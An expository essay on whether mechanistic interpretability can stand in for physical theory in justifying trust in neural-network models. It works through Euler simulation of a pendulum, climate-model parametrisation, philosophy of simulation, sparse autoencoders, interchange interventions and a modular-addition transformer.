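# Mechanistic interpretability as a substitute for theory in justifying trust in learned models

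## What are theory-based simulations, learned models and mechanistic interpretability?

A computer simulation is a program that calculates, step by step, how some part of the world will behave. Simulations entered science through meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). In much of physics and climate science, their equations come from theories that scientists had accepted long before anyone wrote the code. A learned model does a similar job. It is usually a neural network, a large formula whose adjustable numbers come from fitting recorded data, not from theory. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes internally, with the aim of stating the algorithm it carries out.

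People trust a simulation partly because its equations come from theory, and a learned model lacks that source of trust. If researchers could work out the algorithm a learned model uses, would that give them a comparable reason to rely on it? A swinging pendulum is enough to illustrate the question.

### A pendulum from Newton's law

Take a weight on a light, rigid rod, swinging without friction. This is the target system, the part of the world the model is about. Newton's second law equates force with mass times acceleration. Gravity pulls straight down, but only the part of the pull that lies along the arc changes the swing, and by simple geometry that part is proportional to the sine of the angle q between the rod and the vertical. The textbook chapter *Examples and Numerical Experiments* uses units in which the mass, the rod's length and the strength of gravity all equal 1. In those units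 the law becomes a pair of differential equations, which are equations about rates of change:

q′ = p  
p′ = −sin q

Here p is the momentum and the prime mark means "rate of change over time". The equations hold at every instant. A computer cannot step through infinitely many instants, so the modeller discretises: she picks a short time step h and treats the rates as constant for that long. The simplest recipe is Euler's, from 1768. The new angle is q + h × p, and the new momentum is p − h × sin q. In code:

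```
q, p, h = 0.5, 0.0, 0.2
for step in range(2):
    q, p = q + h*p, p - h*sin(q)
```

The pendulum starts at rest at 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. In the first step, the angle stays at 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5, and the momentum becomes 0 − 0.2 × 0.4794 = −0.0959. In the second step, the angle becomes 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.0959 = 0.4808, and the momentum becomes −0.1918. For a rod one metre long, the two steps cover about an eighth of a second.

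The exact solution of the equations gives an angle of 0.4621 at that time, so the program is already off by nearly 0.02. The computed pendulum has also gained about 8 per cent in energy in two steps, although the equations keep energy constant, and it swings wider and wider as the program runs. These errors come from the discretisation, not from Newton's laws. A known remedy is to update the momentum first and then use the new momentum to update the angle. After two steps this variant is no more accurate (it gives 0.4431), but over long runs its motion stays on what looks like a closed curve, as the exact motion does.

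Orbits can be simulated the same way, with the inverse-square law of gravity in place of the sine. The same chapter sets up the sun and the five outer planets from their positions on 5 September 1994 and steps them forward in time. Theory is only the starting point for bigger simulations, as the philosopher Eric Winsberg has long argued. A climate model, for example, also contains parametrisations, which are simplified formulas that stand in for clouds and other processes too small for its grid.

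### The same pendulum from data

Now suppose nobody has Newton's law, but somebody has records of pendulums swinging. Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) studied nearly this situation in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, using records from an accurate simulation rather than a laboratory. They generated 100 swings of the unit pendulum from random starting angles and momenta, each between −1 and 1, and logged the state every 0.01 time units. They estimated how fast the angle and momentum were changing from neighbouring entries in the log. Seventy of the swings gave them 69,930 training examples, each pairing a state with its rates of change.

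Their plain network takes in two numbers, q and p, and puts out two, its estimates of q′ and p′. It has three layers of 64 units between input and output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results together with a constant of its own, and squashes the total into the range from −1 to 1. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to every unit in the next layer. The weights and constants make up 8,642 adjustable parameters, which start out random. Training compares the network's outputs with the recorded rates, sums up the mismatch in a single number called the loss (here the average squared error), and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Kemunto and colleagues went through the examples 300 times. On swings kept out of training, the finished network's estimates were off by roughly 0.0004, while the rates themselves run as high as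 about 1.4.

To forecast, a modeller replaces the equations with the network and steps forward as before. Kemunto and colleagues did this with a more accurate stepping rule than Euler's. Over a third of a swing, the forecast was indistinguishable by eye from the reference. Over about 16 swings, the average squared error grew roughly ten-thousandfold, though this varied widely across five training runs. They also trained a second network whose rates of change always derive from a single learned energy function, and its energy error after 16 swings was 42 times smaller than the plain network's. A modeller can therefore build some theory into a learned model through its design. The plain network has no such theory built in, so it makes the cleaner comparison.

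Given those starting values, no swing in the plain network's training data can have gone beyond about 88 degrees from the vertical. A pendulum pushed hard enough to go over the top is therefore outside the data. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those in which people use it. The low test error doesn't show how the network would perform in such a case, because the test swings came from the same range of starts. Even within that range, the network's energy error was about five times larger for the most energetic third of swings than for the least energetic third.

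The difficulty is general. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested the main families of methods for learning dynamical systems from data and found that they fail to generalise across the whole range of possible states. They say one would expect such generalisation from "any viable scientific theory". The situation may be improving. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) still call the problem "essentially unresolved", but they report accurate forecasts across tipping points into kinds of behaviour absent from the training data, after changing structural assumptions in earlier models.

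### Both models are opaque

It is not quite right to say that a person can see how the simulation works but not how the network works, at least on the definition of opacity that the philosopher Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, describes this definition as the earliest and most often cited. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if and only if the agent does not know, at that time, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

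Both notions depend on who is examining the computation. The two Euler steps above are transparent to anyone with a pocket calculator, but a forecast of 100 time units in steps of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps, and a weather model takes far more arithmetic. Humphreys argues that no human can examine and justify every element of such a computation, and he counts this among the things that make computational science philosophically new. Simulations are therefore opaque in his sense, and most are essentially opaque to humans.

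Neural networks are also opaque, for much the same reason. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which property of a network prevents an expert from saying, on inspection, why a given input leads to a given output. He starts with a model that everyone finds transparent and adds one property at a time. A small decision tree, made of a few nested if-then rules, is easy to follow. Nobody can follow a tree with millions of rules, even though each rule is just as simple, so size alone can make a model opaque. Philosophers have drawn finer distinctions since Humphreys defined opacity, but both simulations and neural networks are opaque by his original definition.

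So opacity alone cannot explain why people trust simulations more readily. An earlier definition by Humphreys, from 2004 and quoted by Greif, comes closer. He described transparency as the ability to break the path from input to output into modular steps, each "methodologically acceptable" by itself and in combination with the others. The pendulum simulation's user has not checked all 10,000 steps, but she knows the one rule that every step follows and can defend it. The network's user also knows a rule that every unit follows (multiply, add, squash), but he cannot defend the particular 8,642 numbers except by observing that they gave a low loss.

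### Warrant and accuracy

Warrant is whatever makes it reasonable to believe a model's output. An output is accurate if it is right or close to right. Warrant and accuracy often occur together, but an output can have either without the other. If a rod is measured slightly wrong, a careful simulation of it can produce a forecast that turns out wrong even though its user had good reason to believe it. A lucky guess is accurate even though nobody had reason to believe it.

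A record of accurate forecasts gives some reason to trust a model. If the pendulum network has done well on thousands of gentle swings, it is reasonable to believe its prediction for the next gentle swing. It is less clear how far beyond such cases that trust should extend. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in data kept out of training had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best summarised its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different wrong formula for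 each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas did not include distance at all.

That experiment concerns how the network behaves after further training on a new task. It does not directly establish what computation produces the orbit forecasts. That computation might be orderly without being Newton's. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the computation itself. They trained transformers on idealised elliptical orbits and varied how many past positions each network could use. With 100 past positions, the network's activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse, which Kepler used to describe orbits. With only two, they encoded the gravitational force, as in Newton's theory.

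The network that fitted ellipses forecast better, because noise in any one point has little effect on a curve drawn through many. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would choose it. But a comet that passes close to Jupiter departs from its ellipse, so a person forecasting its path has a reason to prefer the network that works from forces, despite its lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for the kind of model scientists want. They speculate that only the force-based network would carry over to situations unlike its training data.

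### Looking inside the network

Liu and colleagues could draw their contrast only because they examined the network's activations as well as its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as trying to identify the features, circuits and learned algorithms that produce a network's behaviour. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers take to stand for something, such as the angle of a rod, and a circuit is a part of the network that they think performs a particular computation. The field has no agreed formal definition of a "mechanistic description", but *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) shows what success might look like. The researchers studied a transformer trained on the simple harmonic oscillator, which describes a pendulum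 when its swings are small. They listed methods the network might be using, searched its activations for the intermediate quantities each method would need, and concluded that it used the matrix exponential method, which numerical analysts already knew. In *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026), the researchers replaced the network with equations. They had designed the network from the outset so that it could be separated into parts people could understand, and the equations they extracted performed better than the network itself beyond the training data.

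Nobody has tested what happens when the pendulum is pushed over the top. The simulation's user can still say why her update rule should hold there. Gravity pulls straight down and the part of the pull along the arc is given by the sine at every angle, and Newton's laws were established on falling bodies and planets that have nothing to do with this rod. The network's user has his test scores, none of them from a swing beyond 88 degrees. If an analyst took his network apart and told him exactly what it computes, he would know the rule his model follows, as the simulation's user knows hers. That rule might be a sine, but it might equally be the polynomial q − q³/6 + q⁵/120, which stays within half a per cent of the sine over every training swing. At the top of the circle, where the true pull along the arc is zero, the polynomial gives about half of gravity's full strength. The question is whether,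 once he knows the rule, he could also say why it should hold where nobody has tested it, as she can.

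## What does theory give a simulation, and what does a learned model lack?

The pendulum simulation has theoretical grounding, which the network trained on recorded swings lacks. Theoretical grounding is the support a model gets when its structure derives from a theory that other evidence confirms well. But a frictionless pendulum is close to the most favourable case, because its equations fit on two lines and leave nothing out. The simulations that scientists depend on are much messier, and philosophers disagree about how much support a well-confirmed theory gives them.

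Much of that argument goes back to Eric Winsberg's 1999 account of simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view as holding that knowledge from simulations is "downward", "motley" and "autonomous". It is downward because modellers usually start from accepted theory and rely on it when they draw conclusions about the target system. It is motley because the results also depend on parametrisations, numerical methods, coding tricks, fictions, hardware and laborious calibration. It is autonomous because nobody can check it entirely against observation, since people mostly simulate what they cannot easily observe, such as the climate in 2090.

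The interesting simulations are those where modellers can't check every result, and so need theory as a reason to believe them, but where theory still leaves something to calibrate. Winsberg had the physical sciences in mind, and Wendy Parker has objected that his account fits badly where modellers have no established theory to start from, as in many simulations of social behaviour, where the programmer gives each simulated person a few rules and watches what happens. Such simulations are in much the same position as a learned model, so the useful comparison is between learned models and theory-driven simulations.

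### What a modeller gets from theory

"Downward" covers several kinds of help, and a learned model could conceivably have only some of them. A climate model has all of them to some degree. It divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and calculates, step by step, how the contents of each box change over time. In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin (2023) describes such models as computer code for equations from classical physics, including the Navier–Stokes equations, which are Newton's second law written for a fluid.

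Those equations are supported by evidence from outside the simulation's own tests. Engineers and physicists have tried them on pipes, ships and wings for well over a century, so there is some reason to trust a climate model before anyone compares it with a weather record. Outside evidence can also count against a model. Kawamleh (2021), in *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, gives an example from convection, the rising of warm air that builds storm clouds. To represent it, modellers need an assumption that links the small-scale process to the large-scale quantities the model computes. A common one was that cumulus clouds form only where the air is unstable in a particular way. In 1979 Thompson and colleagues published observations in which instability and convection were inversely related. These observations of the weather, made independently of the models, lowered confidence in the projections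 of models with that assumption.

Theory also gives the modeller a reason to expect accuracy in conditions nobody has tested. No one has observed the present continents under an atmosphere four degrees warmer, but Newton's second law would apply to that air as it does to today's. This reason does not extend to parts of the simulation that the theory does not cover, such as a cloud formula fitted to present-day storms.

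A theory can be just as useful for predicting where an approximation will fail. When air flows over a flat plate, its viscosity (its internal friction) hardly matters a few centimetres from the surface, so a modeller can omit it from the equations there. Right next to the plate, the air sticks to the surface and friction dominates. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, by Termine, Ratti and Facchini, recalls Margaret Morrison's discussion of this case, in which modellers divide the flow into two regions and use a different approximation in each. The theory also gives the thickness of the region near the plate. For air moving at 5 metres a second along a plate one metre long, the standard formula gives just under 9 millimetres at the far end. A modeller whose grid boxes are 5 centimetres wide therefore knows before running the simulation that its friction near the plate will be wrong.

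Theory also gives a simulation's variables fixed meanings. If a number in a climate model represents the temperature of a box of air, it does so in calm weather and in storms, in 1979 and in 2090, so anyone can compare it with a thermometer reading. The other kinds of help depend on these fixed meanings. Thompson's observations could count against a convection formula only because "instability" meant the same thing in the model as it did over the Atlantic.

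### How far the support reaches

Theoretical support is weaker for parametrisations, such as the formulas for storm clouds. They contain numbers that neither first principles nor observations pin down well, so modellers tune them, adjusting the numbers until the model's output fits the record better. Kawamleh points out that a good fit to the past is then poor evidence that the model represents the process properly, since the modellers adjusted it to get that fit. This worry reflects a general rule that scientists need separate data for tuning a model and for confirming it, which an abstract on PhilArchive calls "far from obviously true". Even so, tuning a formula to today's climate gives little reason to trust it in a warmer one.

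Slashdot's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines*, a summary from February 2026, attributes more than half of the variation between climate predictions to clouds. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) discusses several models whose equilibrium climate sensitivity, roughly the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was outside the range scientists expected from earlier work. These models share their basic physics with the models inside that range.

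Some of what modellers add contradicts the theory. A strong shock wave in ordinary air is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, far thinner than any practical grid box, and a program that tries to compute the jump directly tends to produce spurious ripples. The usual remedy, artificial viscosity, makes the simulated fluid much stickier than the real one, which spreads the shock over several boxes. Winsberg calls this component a fiction, although the model as a whole is not one. The fiction can still be checked, because mass, momentum and energy have to balance across the shock whatever its thickness. A physicist can therefore work out how fast the shock should travel and see whether the smeared version travels at that speed. Other cases are harder to check. Modellers sometimes choose the equations partly to cancel errors that come from the grid, as with the Arakawa operator in atmospheric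 models, and then nobody can neatly separate whether the equations are right from whether the program solves them accurately.

In 2010 Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that when a climate model goes wrong, it is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to tell which part is at fault. O'Loughlin sets out their reasons. The sub-models for air, sea, clouds and vegetation exchange information throughout a run, so the output comes from their interaction and is not a sum of separate results. Programmers also write kludges, inelegant patches that improve the performance of the whole model at the time. Later components come to depend on these patches, which makes them hard to remove. The result is a form of holism, in which evidence bears on the whole model and modellers cannot divide it among the parts. Lenhard and Winsberg pointed to international projects that ran many climate models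 side by side, partly in the hope of tracing each model's strengths and weaknesses to particular components, but kept postponing that aim. In *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard (2018) adds that parametrisation, tuning and kludging all erode the boundaries between components, and that modellers cannot entirely do without any of them.

O'Loughlin thinks this is too pessimistic. Lenhard and Winsberg themselves grant that scientists tracked down some errors. In a later and more impressive case, modellers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research gave their model new emissions data, and its surface temperatures came out too high. They ran it nearly 300 times in varying configurations and traced the trouble mainly to the components that produce clouds, which respond to aerosols in the air. A holist could object that the runs implicated the cloud components only in combination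 with everything else. O'Loughlin replies that this objection would apply to any diagnosis, which would make it pointless to cite the record of the comparison projects. Those projects involve dozens of models from different institutions, which makes errors hard to diagnose for reasons that have little to do with the internal workings of any one model. *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* attributes the problem to poor software engineering, which would make it at least partly curable.

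Three hundred runs is a lot of work for one error, but the team had somewhere to look because they knew what each component represented.

### Does a theory's warrant pass to the software?

Symons and Alvarado (2019) argue in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* that even if a theory and its equations are right, trust in the theory does not automatically extend to a program built on it. People don't trust someone to do mathematics well merely because the rules of mathematics are sound; they want evidence that the person is good at it. On their view, a simulation likewise needs its own evidence.

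Symons and Alvarado were arguing against philosophers who hold that warrant does carry over. Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms (2014) and Claus Beisbart (2017) drew on Tyler Burge's idea that, other things being equal, people are entitled to rely on their senses and on what others tell them without first proving either reliable. Burge applied this idea to mathematical proofs that depend on a computer. Barberousse and Vorms extended it to simulations, where they saw a chain of warrant from the experts, the methods and the underlying mathematics to the output. Beisbart argued that a simulation embodies the work of so many specialists that nobody can go through it all, so it is reasonable to trust its results as we would testimony, on the assumption that the simulation works.

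Symons and Alvarado reply that simulations differ from proofs in how their results are justified. In a computer-assisted proof, as Burge describes it, the warrant is mathematical from start to finish. A simulation introduces tuned numbers, approximations and patches that need empirical support. They also see good reason not to assume that complex code works. Symons and Jack Horner had argued earlier that typical scientific software contains more than 100 million possible paths through its branching instructions, far too many to test.

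The pendulum program supports them. Newton's laws are extremely well confirmed for a swinging weight, yet Euler's method still gave the simulated pendulum extra energy. We can call that an error because the equations keep energy constant. Modellers catch many faults in a similar way, by running the program on a case with a known exact solution or by making the grid finer and checking whether the answer converges. So the theory does not guarantee the output, but it gives modellers a standard for testing the software, even for conditions that nobody has observed. Symons and Alvarado could accept this, since they want trust in simulations to rest on established theory together with empirical evidence and good engineering.

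### Is a learned model free of theory?

It is tempting to think that learned models simply have no theory in them. Termine and colleagues defend a careful version of this thought, and they begin with a model that plainly does have some. The standard model of an epidemic divides a population into people who are susceptible, infectious, or removed (recovered or dead). If S, I and R are the three shares of the population, then in the usual form

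S′ = −βSI  
I′ = βSI − γI  
R′ = γI

Here β measures how readily the infection spreads, and γ is the rate at which infectious people recover or die. Epidemiologists derived these equations by reasoning that a new infection takes contact between an infectious person and a susceptible one, which is why S and I are multiplied together. They use data only to estimate β and γ. Because γ has a fixed meaning, a doctor can estimate it without the model. If patients stay infectious for ten days on average, γ is 0.1 per day. If a new drug halves that time, the modeller knows to change γ to 0.2 per day.

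Termine and colleagues contrast this with Netty, an imaginary network trained to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Its builder can make it detect arthritis instead by retraining it on knee scans of a similar format and perhaps adjusting a few settings, without learning anything about knees. Economists have also moved the epidemic model to a new field, the spread of financial risk, but they had to assume that risk passes between institutions much as a disease passes between people. Termine and colleagues call the construction of networks "theory-indifferent" because no step requires a theory of the subject. Builders may still use such theory, as the designers of the protein-structure model AlphaFold did, and scientists need it to use the results.

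Deep networks also change which variables a model uses. Researchers predicting psychiatric disorders from brain scans used to measure features chosen for theoretical reasons, such as cortical thickness. A deep network constructs its own intermediate quantities during training, and these may correspond to nothing a neurologist would recognise.

Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that theory-free learning is impossible. Learning from data is induction, and philosophers since Hume have recognised that observations alone never justify a general conclusion. The "no free lunch" theorems are a mathematical counterpart. Suppose an unknown rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of four inputs. Once a learner has the correct answers for three inputs, only two of the 16 possible rules remain, and they disagree about the fourth. Without some assumption about which rules are likelier, the learner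 can do no better than guess at random. Andrews finds such assumptions in how scientists frame the problem, collect and label the data, design and train the model, and decide what counts as success. Andrews warns that researchers who pretend they have made none end up mistaking statistical artefacts for discoveries.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. The design of a network like Netty assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that the same patterns can appear in any part of the image. This is a substantial assumption, and training would fail without something like it, so Andrews is right that the network does not learn from data alone. But the assumption is about images, and it works equally well for brains, knees and cats, so Termine and colleagues are also right that nobody needed any anatomy. Even AlphaFold fits both accounts. Andrews treats it as the prime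 example of success through theory, while Termine and colleagues treat it as a case in which the builders put in theory that the method doesn't require. Unlike the epidemic model, Netty lacks assumptions about its target system that somebody has confirmed on other evidence.

### Theory in the training data

Learned weather models complicate matters because physics can enter them through their training data. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, forecasts the weather worldwide without solving any equations of motion. Its makers trained it on ERA5, a record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps in that record, which the Centre fills by running a physics-based forecasting model and repeatedly correcting it towards the observations. Many of the numbers in GraphCast's training data therefore come partly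 from fluid dynamics. Termine and colleagues use the term "theory-infection" for theory that enters a model in this way without playing any part in its construction.

A network trained on examples from a physics simulation inherits some theoretical grounding within the range of those examples, but not beyond it. The pendulum network's training examples all came from a simulation of Newton's law, yet its user had no reason to trust it past 88 degrees. The theory constrains the examples, but training determines how the network fills in between and beyond them.

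Kawamleh describes a climate experiment that tested the point directly. Models that compute large storm clouds explicitly need too much computing power for long global projections, so in 2018 Stephan Rasp, Michael Pritchard and Pierre Gentine trained a nine-layer network to imitate one. From about a year of the model's output, some 140 million examples, the network learned to predict how unresolved processes change heat and moisture in each column of air. They then put the network into a global climate model in place of the usual parametrisation, and ran it for 5 years and for 50. It reproduced the detailed model's average climate and main patterns of variability. When they changed the sea surface temperature by up to 3 degrees, the model ran stably. At 4 degrees, the belt of heavy rain near the equator faded, unrealistic patterns developed in the lower atmosphere, and temperatures were wrong,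 especially in the stratosphere.

Kawamleh lists three other studies from 2018 to 2020 and counts all of them as failures to generalise, which she attributes to the networks not representing any physical process. A traditional parametrisation includes a claim about how convection works, which observers can test, as Thompson and colleagues did. With a network, scientists can only compare outputs, and in Rasp's case they compared them with a detailed model that itself contained tuned formulas. Kawamleh also gives an example of what representing the process can achieve. In 2001 climate scientists did not know whether changes in clouds would increase or reduce global warming. By the fifth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, they could say that an increase was likely, and she credits much of this progress to fine-scale models that directly represent the processes in low clouds.

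The failures are better established than her explanation of them. Four studies, the latest from 2020, cannot show that networks of this kind must fail in a warmer climate, and more recent forecasts across tipping points by Trede and colleagues suggest that a different design can help. By her own account, extensive tuning makes traditional parametrisations doubtful in a changed climate too. The argument about evidence is stronger, because even if Rasp's network had worked at 4 degrees, its users would have had no good reason to expect that before they tried it.

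Climate modellers disagree about how much theory to keep. According to Slashdot, Tapio Schneider's group at the California Institute of Technology uses machine learning to set the cloud parameters inside traditional physical equations, so each parameter keeps its meaning. Yuval, a co-author of one of the studies on Kawamleh's list, would rather let the algorithm learn how clouds behave from high-resolution data, and told Communications of the ACM that this would be "much more accurate" than a simplified theory. Yuval may well be right about accuracy, but, as with the network that fitted ellipses to orbits, accuracy on familiar cases is only part of what a forecaster needs.

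### Could a theory of networks make up for it?

A theory of the networks themselves, rather than of clouds or planets, might help. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that researchers are already building one, which it calls learning mechanics. The goal is to derive from first principles how a network's parameters change during training and how well the trained network performs. The paper cites as evidence that mathematicians can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly, and that networks become easier to analyse in certain limits, such as when their layers are infinitely wide. Researchers have also found simple empirical laws for overall performance, learned to separate the effects of several training settings, and seen the same behaviour in very different networks. The paper argues that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because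 they are opaque, since anyone with access to a network can record every weight and activation. It compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expects the two to support each other.

Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, trace the opacity of simulations to complexity and the opacity of deep learning to the method itself. This gives some reason to think that overcoming deep learning's opacity would require learning about the learning process. Little is known about that process at present. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers can make some predictions about deep learning, such as that more computing power tends to improve performance, but that these typically hold only in closely related settings. By contrast, the same law of gravity applies to objects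 at the Earth's surface and to the Moon's orbit.

Even if learning mechanics succeeded completely, it would contain nothing about convection, so the user of a network would still need evidence about the target system from elsewhere. Similarly, an astronomer who understands her telescope knows when to distrust an image, but she cannot work out from the optics what the stars are doing. A theory of learning could be valuable in the same way if it predicted from a network's design and training data where the network would become inaccurate. The user would then have something like the modeller's knowledge that her friction is wrong within 9 millimetres of the plate. Even this may be optimistic, because the theory aims mainly at coarse averages over training, and the user wants to know about one particular network.

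### What a substitute would have to supply

Mechanistic interpretability starts from that one particular network. To stand in for theory, it would have to give the network's user roughly what a climate modeller gets from physics:

- evidence for the rule the network follows that does not come from the network's own test scores;
- a reason to expect the rule to hold in conditions outside the training data;
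- a way to find out in advance where it will fail;
- internal quantities that keep the same meaning from case to case, and that people can measure independently;
- evidence that the network really does follow the rule, since Symons and Alvarado's point about software applies to networks too.

Interpretability would not have to supply any of these perfectly, because physics doesn't supply them perfectly for climate models. If Rasp and his colleagues had traced the failure at 4 degrees to a component whose function they understood, even after 300 runs, they would have been about as well placed as the modellers who found the fault in their simulated clouds.

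## How is the algorithm inside a network recovered?

In practice, a substitute for theory would first have to supply evidence that the network follows the proposed rule, because researchers can't address the other questions until they have a rule to study. To find the rule, they generally split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and then test the description by changing the parts and checking whether the output changes as predicted. One of the most thoroughly studied cases is a small network that learned to add whole numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock.

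### Splitting a network into parts

The pendulum network has 192 units between input and output, and an analyst could treat each unit as a part. This often works badly in larger networks, because a single unit commonly responds to several unrelated things and a single feature commonly involves many units. A layer can also carry more features than it has units, as long as only a few features are active at a time.

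A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such features. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to a language model. Let x be the list of activations in one layer. In the form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses, with simpler letters, the autoencoder computes

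f = ReLU(Ex + e)  
x̂ = Df + d

ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. E and D are tables of weights, and e and d are lists of constants, all of which training adjusts. The list f has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, giving how strongly that feature is active, and it is usually much longer than x. Each column of D is a feature's direction, the pattern of activity that the feature adds to the layer. The result x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x from the active features. Training minimises

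loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and λ sets the price of using features.

Suppose a layer has two units, and three features point in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). These directions are the columns of D and also the rows of E, and all the constants are zero. If the activation is x = (−1, 1.732), multiplying it by the rows of E gives −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns these into f = (0, 2, 0). Only the second feature is active, with strength 2, and the reconstruction is 2 × (−0.5, 0.866) = (−1, 1.732), which equals x. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

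The list (1, 3, 1) would rebuild x just as well, because the three directions add up to zero. But its loss would be 0.5, so training favours the sparser list. Without the reconstruction term, the list with the lowest loss would be all zeros for any x.

The method can also fail in this example. If the first two features are both active with strength 2, then x = (1, 1.732), and the autoencoder returns f = (1, 1, 0), half the correct strength for each. A real autoencoder has far more units, but it still relies on few features being active at once. Whatever its reconstruction misses belongs to the residual, the part of a network's computation that an explanation leaves out.

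The penalty can also be lowered without making f sparser. Doubling the length of a direction and halving its entry in f leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the loss. To prevent this, programmers often fix the length of every direction, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries of f, according to *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

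An analyst who already suspects which patterns a network uses can look for them directly, without an autoencoder, as researchers did when they split up the network that adds.

### Testing a description by intervening

A sparse autoencoder returns features without labels. To work out what a feature does, researchers usually look at the inputs that activate it strongly and at the parts of the network it feeds into. Descriptions based on those inputs are correlational, because a feature can be active whenever something is present in the input and still have no effect on the output. Researchers therefore intervene by changing the feature's activation and checking whether the output changes.

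The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the output gets worse, the network depended on the part, but ablation gives little evidence of what the part contributed.

In activation patching, researchers run a network on one input and record the activation of one part of it, then run the network on a second input and overwrite that part's activation with the recorded one. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, the part carries some of the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

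An interchange intervention uses the same operation to test whether a network implements a specific algorithm. For example, a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, might first compute x + y, store the result in a certain group of units, and then add z. To test this, researchers run the network on 4, 5 and 7, where the stored result should be 9. They then run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the group's activations with those from the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the group stores y + z instead, the output will be 1 + 12 = 13. If the network doesn't use the group at all, the output will still be 6. Testing the unaltered network can't distinguish these possibilities, because it would give the right sum in all three cases.

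*Causal Abstraction* (2023) builds a general theory on this idea. A proposal needs an algorithm and also a translation, τ, which says which states of the network correspond to which states of the algorithm. Now alter some state of the algorithm, and make the corresponding alteration in the network. Write A* for the altered algorithm and N* for the altered network. The algorithm is a correct abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every such pair of alterations,

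τ(N*(x)) = A*(τ(x))

In words, running the altered network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the input and running the altered algorithm.

Researchers measure how often the algorithm and the network agree over many pairs of inputs. At 100 per cent, the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and at any lower figure it does so approximately. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes approximation as the practical aim for large language models. The percentage is one measure of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the network computes.

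### A network that learned to add

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. This kind of addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. The network first turns each number into a list of 128 activations, called an embedding. An attention layer then combines the lists for the two numbers, a layer of 512 units processes the result, and a final step scores each of the 113 possible answers. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

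The network soon got the training sums right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned trigonometry. Place the numbers from 0 to P − 1 around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers sit next to each other as on a clock face, and with k = 2 each step goes twice as far round. The embedding of a contains its coordinates on this circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and likewise for b. To add the numbers, the network has to add the angles, and two school identities do that with nothing but multiplication, addition and subtraction:

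cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)  
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A third identity gives the score of a candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

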